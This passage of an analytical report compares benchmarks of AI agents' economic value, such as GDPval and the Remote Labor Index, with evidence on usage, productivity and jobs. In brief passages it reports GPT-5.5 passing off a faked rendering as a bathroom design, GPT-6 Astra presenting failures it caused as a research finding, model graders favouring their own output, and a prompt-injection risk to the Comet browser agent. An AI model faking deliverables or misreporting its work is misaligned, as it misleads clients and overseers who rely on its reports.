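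7. Would the score change much with a different connection to the software, or a different model playing the colleagues?
8. Has anyone compared the scores with how agents perform in real workplaces?

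## Grading agents against professionals' finished work

TheAgentCompany tests agents on new tasks modelled on jobs. Another way to tie a benchmark to the economy is to give an agent the instructions for work a professional has already done and have people compare the results. This doesn't require a program that recognises good work, so the test can include a legal brief or an animated advertisement.

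Two tests that compare AI work with professionals' finished work came out in autumn 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. In OpenAI's GDPval, the best model's work was at least as good as a professional's about half the time. In the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, the best agent's work met that standard on one project in 40.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own typical work, and the tasks cover most of the work activities in official US data on these occupations. There are 1,320 tasks, according to the researchers' conference poster, also called *GDPval*, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

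The published tasks would take an expert a median of 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. That is about 75 times as long as the average WebArena task. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the published tasks. In one, a reporter edits a story from a packet of sources, and in the other, a technical sales representative revises a quotation using price and freight lists.

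An expert in the occupation compares the model's output with the professional's without knowing which is which. The expert picks the better one or calls it a tie, and explains the choice in writing. A model typically makes three attempts at each task and three experts judge each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons for the 220 published tasks.

In the first GDPval results, the top model tied with or beat the professional on about 48% of tasks, according to Snorkel AI. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly over time, and that giving models more context, more time to reason or better supporting software raised them further. By May 2026, Li and colleagues reported scores above 70 and thought the benchmark was nearing the limit of the progress it could measure.

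### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought old work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They recruited 358 people, who had done 89 earlier jobs on average, and collected 550 projects at an average price of $41. After removing unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240. Each includes the brief, the files needed for the work, the professional's finished product, and a record of what it cost and how long it took.

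These projects are much bigger than GDPval's tasks. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Together they took over 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000.

The agent receives the brief and the files and hands in its own version of the work. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that the agent's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

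Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Many failures were basic. Of the agents' deliverables, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Other deliverables were complete but unprofessional, such as childlike drawings made of simple shapes.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that developed the index with the company Scale AI, published the newest results in July 2026 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because evaluators had graded only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 15.8% figure matches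 38 of 240 projects, so the Center has presumably graded the rest since.

Part of the improvement came from the agents' setup rather than the models. In the new tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and other work. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center says this loop improved the results but doesn't report by how much.

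### Why the results were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals' typical work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Median human time | 2.34 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Question for the graders | Which version is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this as the commissioned work? |
| Best result in 2025 | About 48% | 2.5% |
| Later result | Above 70 (May 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

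Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as types that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include buildings, games and animations, where an agent has to look at or listen to its work. They attribute many failures to agents' inability to check such work and fix their mistakes. The agents' few successes included report writing, code for interactive charts, and some audio and image projects.

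The scope of a project matters too, because a client may order several things at once and need all of them. An agent with an independent 48% chance of getting each part right would complete 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, of five-part projects. This matches the index's first result by coincidence, but the calculation shows that scope alone could produce a gap this large.

The July results suggest that project length wasn't the main cause. The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. The agents couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons measured on software tasks may therefore not apply to other kinds of work.

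Differences in the supplied context probably explain less of the gap. GDPval's published tasks have a median of one reference file, so the agent has little to search through. But the freelancers also supplied everything the agent needed, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that each project was self-contained. Neither test requires an agent to find out what the client left out.

The remaining factor is the standard for passing. Nobody has graded the same work under both rules, so the number of points that come from the standard is unknown, but an example shows how the two rules can give different results.

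### How work can win a comparison and lose the client

One project in the Remote Labor Index was to redesign a bathroom. The client supplied an official plan of the property, photographs and measurements, and asked for a floor plan with dimensions, furniture options, and realistic pictures of the finished room. GPT-5.5 handed in a good-looking picture that it had faked with an image generator. Its actual 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen.

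Suppose that an expert gives a package like this and a professional's package marks out of ten. The marks are invented.

| | Agent's package | Professional's package |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the pictures | 9 | 6 |
| Clarity of the furniture options | 8 | 6 |
| Match with the real room | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 19 |
| Lowest mark | 3 | 6 |

If the expert prefers the package with the higher total, the agent wins, because its attractive picture makes up for its inaccurate room. But the client is going to order a bath and tiles, so every part has to be good enough to use, and the picture can't correct the room for the builder. If "good enough" means a score of at least five, the client rejects the agent's package and accepts the professional's.

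A real expert might give much more weight to accuracy, or open the 3D model and notice the fake. GDPval's graders can likewise notice a serious error in a spreadsheet or weigh it heavily. The risk of a misleading grade is greatest when the error is hard to see and the good qualities are obvious.

Preference is sometimes a stricter rule than acceptance. A package with marks of 6, 5 and 6 would lose the comparison by two points, even though the client could use all of it. Preference can therefore understate what an agent could do for an employer who needs only adequate work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents only limited credit for adequate work, because their work must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version did.

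If experts choose the model's quotation over a colleague's seven times out of ten, the model can clearly produce useful drafts. But this preference score doesn't measure how many of the drafts could be sent to a customer unchanged.

### Choosing tasks by what workers want to hand over

Li and colleagues argue that both tests' focus on economic value treats agents as substitutes for workers and ignores which duties workers would like to delegate. They built JobBench from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. JobBench's 130 tasks cover 35 occupations and draw only on duties with an average rating above three out of five.

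Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against source material. GDPval's reporting task starts after someone has assembled the sources. In the JobBench task, the agent must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, work out where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities most at risk and prepare material for an article. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison for technical sales. They chose both examples themselves, so these can't show that GDPval leaves out this kind of work in general, but they show how much of a job can come before the part a test includes.

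Workers' wishes are useful evidence about adoption, because people are more likely to use a tool for tasks they dislike. But those wishes are an incomplete guide to economic impact. An employer may automate a duty that workers enjoy if it saves enough money, and automating a duty that everyone hates may save only ten minutes a week. Li and colleagues also considered money, ranking the eligible occupations by total wages.

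SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, makes the opposite objection. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models earn a high return, so it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, insurance and real estate. The best score at launch was 12%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model.

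GDPx may be the best guide to AI companies' revenue, and JobBench to what would make work more pleasant. GDPval's starting point is the most sensible of the three for questions about national output or employment, because an effect on the whole economy has to show up in large sectors.

### What happened when Epoch AI tested its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on the work its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without help.

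In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. The score is the average share of requirements the models met, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. An employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it or start again. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

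The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results.

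The 17-point gap is a good reason not to choose a model for a job by its general benchmark scores, but with so few tasks it could be partly luck. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, as large as the gap.

Epoch also removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task before the October results because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but also makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on those that remain. Some of Epoch's work was ready for automation despite that result.

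### Whose work the tests represent

GDPval is arguably the most broadly representative benchmark of office work, but it leaves out many occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks, created by Snorkel AI, that cover 36 more. These tasks have a median of six reference files and take an expert about four hours, so they may also show whether GDPval's results hold for longer jobs with more to read.

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that involve physical labour, take a long time to evaluate or produce results that their web-based viewer couldn't show, such as work on the parts of websites that users don't see. The median time to complete the index's projects is close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But freelance jobs aren't typical of employment, because a client who hires a stranger online has usually worked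 out what to ask for, while an employee may spend much of the week helping to decide what needs doing.

On the index, the agents of 2025 completed between two and six projects each, too few to rank them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators compare agents' work directly and converted their choices to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, with the human professionals set at 1,000. The rating formula gives Manus a 64% chance of winning a comparison with Gemini. These ratings measure progress among agents that nearly always fail, but an employer still can't use a rejected project, even if it wins the comparison.

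JobBench artificially limits how hard its tasks can be. Li and colleagues kept a task only if several agents' attempts, taken together, met more than 90% of its marking requirements. This is a good way to remove impossible tasks and faulty marking, but it also removes parts of people's jobs that no current agent can do.

### What the scores mean in money

The best JobBench score, 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, measures the share of points earned, not the share of tasks finished. Each task has several groups of yes-or-no criteria, and the agent gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the groups are worth five, three and two points, an agent that fails one criterion in the five-point group and meets all the others scores 50%, even if that mistake ruins the report's conclusion. Epoch's 65% has the same weakness.

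The index's automation rate is easier to interpret because it counts whole projects. The six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. This was half its share of the projects because the ones it completed were worth an average of about $290, compared with $600 for the whole set.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", which is how much the cost of all the projects would fall if clients used the cheapest successful method for each:

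autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful method ÷ cost using only people)

Suppose there are ten projects at $600 each and an agent that charges $50 per attempt and can complete one of them. The cost falls from $6,000 to $5,450, an autoflation of 9.2%, but only if the client knows in advance which project the agent will complete. If the client lets it attempt all ten and then pays people to do the nine it fails, the cost is $5,900 and the saving is 1.7%, not counting the time spent checking the agent's work.

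For Fable 5, the Center set a limit of $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the average freelancer's price. The actual cost is lower because the Center chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach. Clients could also save money by giving agents only the kinds of project they are good at.

### Whether graders agree, and what grading costs

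Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether an agent had completed a project. But graders who fail nearly every project will nearly always agree, even if they pass different ones. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would recognise the same successes, though it will become more informative as agents complete more projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators with more time.

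They also rechecked every project that evaluators had marked as a success. This removes false passes but leaves false fails, so the automation rate is more likely to be too low than too high. Browser Use's one-sided review of WebVoyager attempts made its score more likely to be too high.

Human grading is slow. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so having three people grade 240 projects would take about 137 hours per agent. At the online merchant's pay of $39 an hour, that would cost about $5,300. Li and colleagues use a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to grade a full run of JobBench for about $2.

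To save money, the Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its marks matched people's for four earlier models. The judge then gave 17.9% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, more than double the 6.3% and 8.3% that people gave them. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still help developers track progress. But an agent that can't use design software properly can't inspect a 3D model properly as a judge, and may accept a faked picture.

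According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. Li and colleagues found that their cheap judge's scores were within 0.7% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. JobBench's criteria mostly concern specific facts and figures, which a language model can probably check better than the design of a ring. Still, two models can miss the same errors, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

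### Colleagues, unclear goals and responsibility for errors

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, JobBench and Epoch's test grade products that someone might pay for, which is a large improvement on counting the orders an agent cancels. But they leave out much of what happens before and after the product is made.

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, or teamwork, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work. TheAgentCompany tests some of these skills with simulated colleagues, though on smaller tasks.

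The freelancers' briefs also describe what the client wanted in enough detail for someone else to do the job. The bathroom's owner may have changed their mind several times before the brief was that detailed. Epoch's tasks are more open because a model has to gather context and decide, for example, which experiment would be informative. The models also did worst here.

In ordinary work, a client who dislikes a draft usually asks for changes, and a new employee can ask questions partway through. The tests are harsher in this respect because the agent gets one attempt without human help, so some rejected projects might have needed only a short conversation to fix. The critic agent in the July tests partly replaced the client's comments, but it could only judge the work against the brief.

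Responsibility is harder to test. Evaluators had at most 20 minutes to judge a project that typically took a professional more than a day, and some mistakes emerge only when someone uses the work. Suppose one floor plan in 50 has a wrong measurement that the evaluators miss, and the client then wastes $5,000 on cabinets that don't fit. That averages $100 per plan, half the median price of a project in the index. A freelancer might correct the plan for free or refund the fee to protect their reputation. A business that sells an agent's plans has to bear that cost or pay someone to check every measurement.

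## Comparing scores with use, productivity and employment

An agent could pass every test described so far and still have no economic impact, because nobody uses it or because it saves its users nothing. Evidence about that has to come from outside the benchmarks. There are four main kinds:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How often people use agents, and for what | Use doesn't prove that anyone saved time or money |
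| Randomized trials | Whether AI makes people faster or better at a task | They cover few people and go out of date quickly |
| Company data | Whether a firm's sales or costs changed | Customers who use AI may differ from those who don't |
| National statistics | Whether the whole economy changed | Many other things affect the totals |

### How much people buy through agents

The closest real-world counterpart to WebShop is the consumer shopping agent, which finds a product, fills in the delivery and payment details and places the order. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok can do this, and Meta introduced an agent called Muse in September 2026. Their biggest test so far was the Black Friday to Cyber Monday weekend, 27 to 30 November.

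Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts the orders that agents placed with merchants in the fraud-prevention company's network. Over the holiday week, the number was 197 times its level in the 2025 peak season, but agents bought almost nothing in 2025.

Agents still account for a tiny share of purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents over the weekend. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period in 2025. If this year's total was similar, agents accounted for about 0.05% of the money. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts their share of orders at about 0.016%.

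Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, attributes higher figures to Forter, with agents making 0.4% of online transactions and accounting for 0.2% of their value. These percentages are hard to reconcile because Forter's average order was $218 through an agent and $98 for a direct purchase, so agents' share of the value should be about twice their share of the orders, not half. The two percentages may have different bases. Even on the highest estimate, people placed more than 99% of the orders.

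Other published figures are much larger because they measure something else. Forter separates orders placed by an agent from visits through links in an AI assistant, and from sales that AI influenced in any way. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shops rose 91% in a year, but that figure counts people clicking links. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that AI-driven commerce will make up about 3% of US online sales this year and 15% by 2030. The 3% is 60 times the share from Stripe's data, so it presumably includes many purchases that people made themselves.

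Agents also saved little time over the weekend. At $218 an order, Stripe's $20 million comes to about 92,000 orders. People in Yao and colleagues' experiment took nearly 14 minutes per purchase on Amazon. If agents saved all that time on every order, they saved about 21,000 hours, or roughly what ten full-time employees work in a year. This is a crude estimate for one payment company, and most of those hours were probably the shoppers' own free time.

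### What limits shopping agents

Agents' limited ability is still part of the problem. In autumn 2026 Visa asked 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

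WebShop can't reveal this weakness, because its instructions state the requirements and the agent has no shopper to question. The same is largely true of Online-Mind2Web, where the best human-marked score is almost 98%, so an agent can score well on either benchmark by carrying out clear requests and still be a poor shopping assistant.

Lack of trust also limits how much people use agents. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. That caution is reasonable. Landymore links to a TechCrunch report that more banks are telling customers who use agents that they are on their own, even if they get hacked. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of agents on the market, describes how content on a malicious page could act as a command to Comet, the browser agent from the AI company Perplexity.

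Developers have tried to limit the damage from agents' mistakes. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, which is safer but uses up some of the time the agent saves. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets. These limits cap the loss from a bad purchase, but someone still has to spend time returning the item.

Shops can also block agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, the fashion group Tapestry keeps them off its checkout, and Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own. Amazon's decision matters most, because 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on its website. An outside agent can help someone choose a product sold on Amazon but can't buy it there, however well the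 agent scores on WebShop.

Amazon had earlier threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works like a human assistant. The outcome of this dispute could affect agents' share of purchases more than another ten points on a benchmark would. Better detection of agents might help the shops. *FP-Agent* (2026) studies how websites can recognise seven browsing agents, including Comet and ChatGPT Agent.

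Finally, many people may not need an agent to place the order. Huxiu's article points out that paying on Amazon is already quick and that shoppers spend most of their time deciding what to buy. AI can help with that decision and let the person place the order. The number of orders placed by agents therefore understates AI's effect on shopping, and retailers have trouble measuring the rest. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who discovers a retailer through an agent but completes the purchase elsewhere.

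### Usage records from work

Some people use web agents for their jobs. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that agents can use through MCP, a standard for connecting language models to other software. It also reviews earlier usage studies, which found that people used Comet mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Use of agents that can take actions was concentrated in computer-based work, roughly where one would expect web agents to be useful.

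*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimated the share of each occupation's tasks on which AI could save time and compared it with the share for which people made significant use of Anthropic's Claude. The estimated share was higher in every major group of occupations.

The researchers conclude that AI could save time on far more tasks than people currently use it for. They may well be right, but the predictions may instead be too optimistic, or workers may be using a different company's model, which wouldn't appear in Claude's records. Records of use also don't show whether a task went faster than it would have without AI, which would take an experiment to determine.

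### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes one of the best-known trials, which Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in mature software projects. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, so the comparison doesn't depend on who chose to use it or for what.

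The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

The trial used tools from February to June 2025. METR's own tests that March put the best models' time horizon at about an hour, which suggested they would help with many programming tasks. Both results can be right, because the tests measure whether a model can finish a task alone, while the trial measured whether AI helped people who already knew the project well. Such people work quickly without AI and still have to read, check and correct its output.

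Sixteen people are too few to represent all programmers, and beginners or people working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. But the trial gives a strong reason not to rely on users' impressions, because the same programmers would have reported a large gain in a survey.

The result also went out of date. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 to replace it, with more programmers and newer tools, but concluded that the data were unreliable. A growing number of programmers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speedup too low.

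Suppose AI saves five programmers 40% of their time and saves no time for another five, an average of 20%. If three of the first five refuse to join the trial, the average among the remaining seven is only about 11%.

Some people nevertheless cited the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR made no such claim. The refusals are good evidence that programmers had come to depend on AI within a year of the first trial, but weaker evidence that AI made them more productive, because the programmers in the first trial also felt faster.

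### What companies report

Wahba cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in incremental sales in 2025, or 2% of the company's business. Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. According to Adobe, visits from AI sources on Cyber Monday 2026 were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits.

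None of the three figures comes from an agent shopping alone, and the last two don't show that AI caused the extra spending. Someone who asks Sparky for advice may already be planning a big purchase, and someone who arrives through a link from an AI assistant may have almost finished choosing. A shop could test whether its assistant increases spending by offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend.

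The small number of visits from AI also limits the amounts. Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Adobe reports about twice as much revenue per visit from AI traffic as from other traffic. These figures suggest that AI links bring in less than about 2% of online revenue.

A gain for one shop may not be a gain for the economy. If Amazon's assistant persuades people to buy shoes there instead of at Macy's, Amazon's sales rise but national output hardly changes. Output would rise if the assistant helped the same staff serve more customers, or if shoppers wasted less money on things they didn't want. Sales figures can't separate these effects.

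### What national statistics can and can't settle

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range over the previous two years. In a report covered by Axios the same month, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attributed the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs, and named AI only as a possible cause.

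National totals don't strongly support either of two opposing readings of these figures. A sceptic could argue that benchmark scores mean little, because the record on WebArena rose from 14% to 74% in under three years and productivity growth is unremarkable. Someone more impressed by the scores could cite the missing jobs as evidence that companies have begun to do without junior office staff.

The size of the affected work is one reason. A rough formula for the hours that a new tool saves is

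share of hours saved = share of workers who use it × share of their time it affects × reduction in that time

Suppose 20% of workers use web agents, and the agents affect 10% of their working time and cut that time by 30%. The economy then saves 0.6% of its working hours. Spread over three years, this adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, even if everyone uses the saved time productively. Productivity growth can vary by more than that for other reasons, so web agents could be quite useful at work without a visible effect on economy-wide productivity growth.

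The effect of the missing jobs is also hard to detect in the productivity figures. The United States has about 160 million workers. If AI had replaced all 1.5 million missing jobs with no loss of output, output per worker would be about 0.9% higher, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year since April 2023. So a productivity figure of 2.1% is compatible with AI having caused all of the shortfall or none of it.

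The timing makes it less likely that web agents started the fall in white-collar employment. The fall began in spring 2023, and the best agents still failed most of WebArena's tasks that year. Other uses of AI, employers' expectations of what AI would soon do, higher interest rates, and overhiring during the pandemic could each have contributed.

Economic effects also take time to appear. A company has to choose a system, connect it to its software, decide who checks the work and then perhaps wait for someone to leave before it saves a salary. Productivity can fall during this period, because staff spend time on the new system before it is of much use. An agent with a record score in February might have no measurable effect by November and a large one a few years later. But someone could use the same reasoning to excuse a useless agent indefinitely, so anyone who relies on it should say how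 long the delay will be.

### Whether anyone has linked scores to outcomes

No published study seems to have examined whether scores on WebShop, Mind2Web or WebArena predict adoption, productivity or employment. The closest research addresses only part of that question.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* tested whether its new benchmarks for particular occupations predicted GDPval scores for the same occupations, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted those scores at least as well as existing general benchmarks did. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap substitute for GDPval, but GDPval is itself a benchmark, so a score that predicts GDPval results may still not predict what happens in a company.

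*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) comes closer to measuring economic impact. It reports experiments on how progress in language models affects the productivity of people who use them for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The experiments measure what the person and the model achieve together, which most benchmarks leave out. But they use set tasks, so the results can't show whether an employer would adopt the model or what would happen to jobs.

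Researchers could study the relationship between WebArena scores and productivity directly. They could give several agents with different scores to randomly chosen staff at online shops, then record how many orders each group processed per hour, including the time spent fixing mistakes. Five agents would be too few to estimate the relationship precisely, but they would provide more evidence than there is now.

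### Whether better agents will spread faster

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients benefit sooner only if the trials change too. The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

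If they are right, even a perfect benchmark of office work would be a poor guide to when the economic impact will come. A forecaster would learn more from how fast companies rewrite their procedures and from who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the opposing view that sufficiently advanced AI will remove the obstacles. They say many heads of AI companies hold this view. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also rejects the comparison with earlier technologies and argues that people like the comparison partly because they want it to be true.

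A more modest argument for a shorter delay doesn't require superintelligence. Electricity was slow to change factories because their owners had to rebuild them around it. A web agent uses the web pages a company already has. As agents get better at this, companies have less to rebuild, which shortens the delay.

Shopping provides some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google developed protocols that let agents order directly from a shop's systems, but each shop has to support them. Muse and Grok use the shop's ordinary pages. According to Forter, those pages handled 15% of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. Total agent orders rose about sixteenfold over roughly the same period. Orders through ordinary pages therefore grew about 85-fold, compared with about fourfold for orders through the protocols. Muse, which Forter first detected on 21 September, was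 placing more than half of all agent orders by late November.

That is very fast adoption by the standards of most business software, and the shops didn't have to do anything. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, described it as a three-month-old technology whose users seem to be coming back. Yet agents still place well under 1% of orders. The remaining obstacles, such as Amazon blocking an agent or a bank not refunding an agent's mistakes, are mostly the kind Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, and agents that are better at using websites won't remove them.

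I think the modest argument is right about work that one person can hand over without asking anyone, such as coding or shopping. It is much less convincing for work that needs a manager's approval, access to customers' records or someone to take the blame. Most tasks in WebArena's store-management system are of this second kind, since few shop owners would give an unfamiliar agent full access to their order and customer records.
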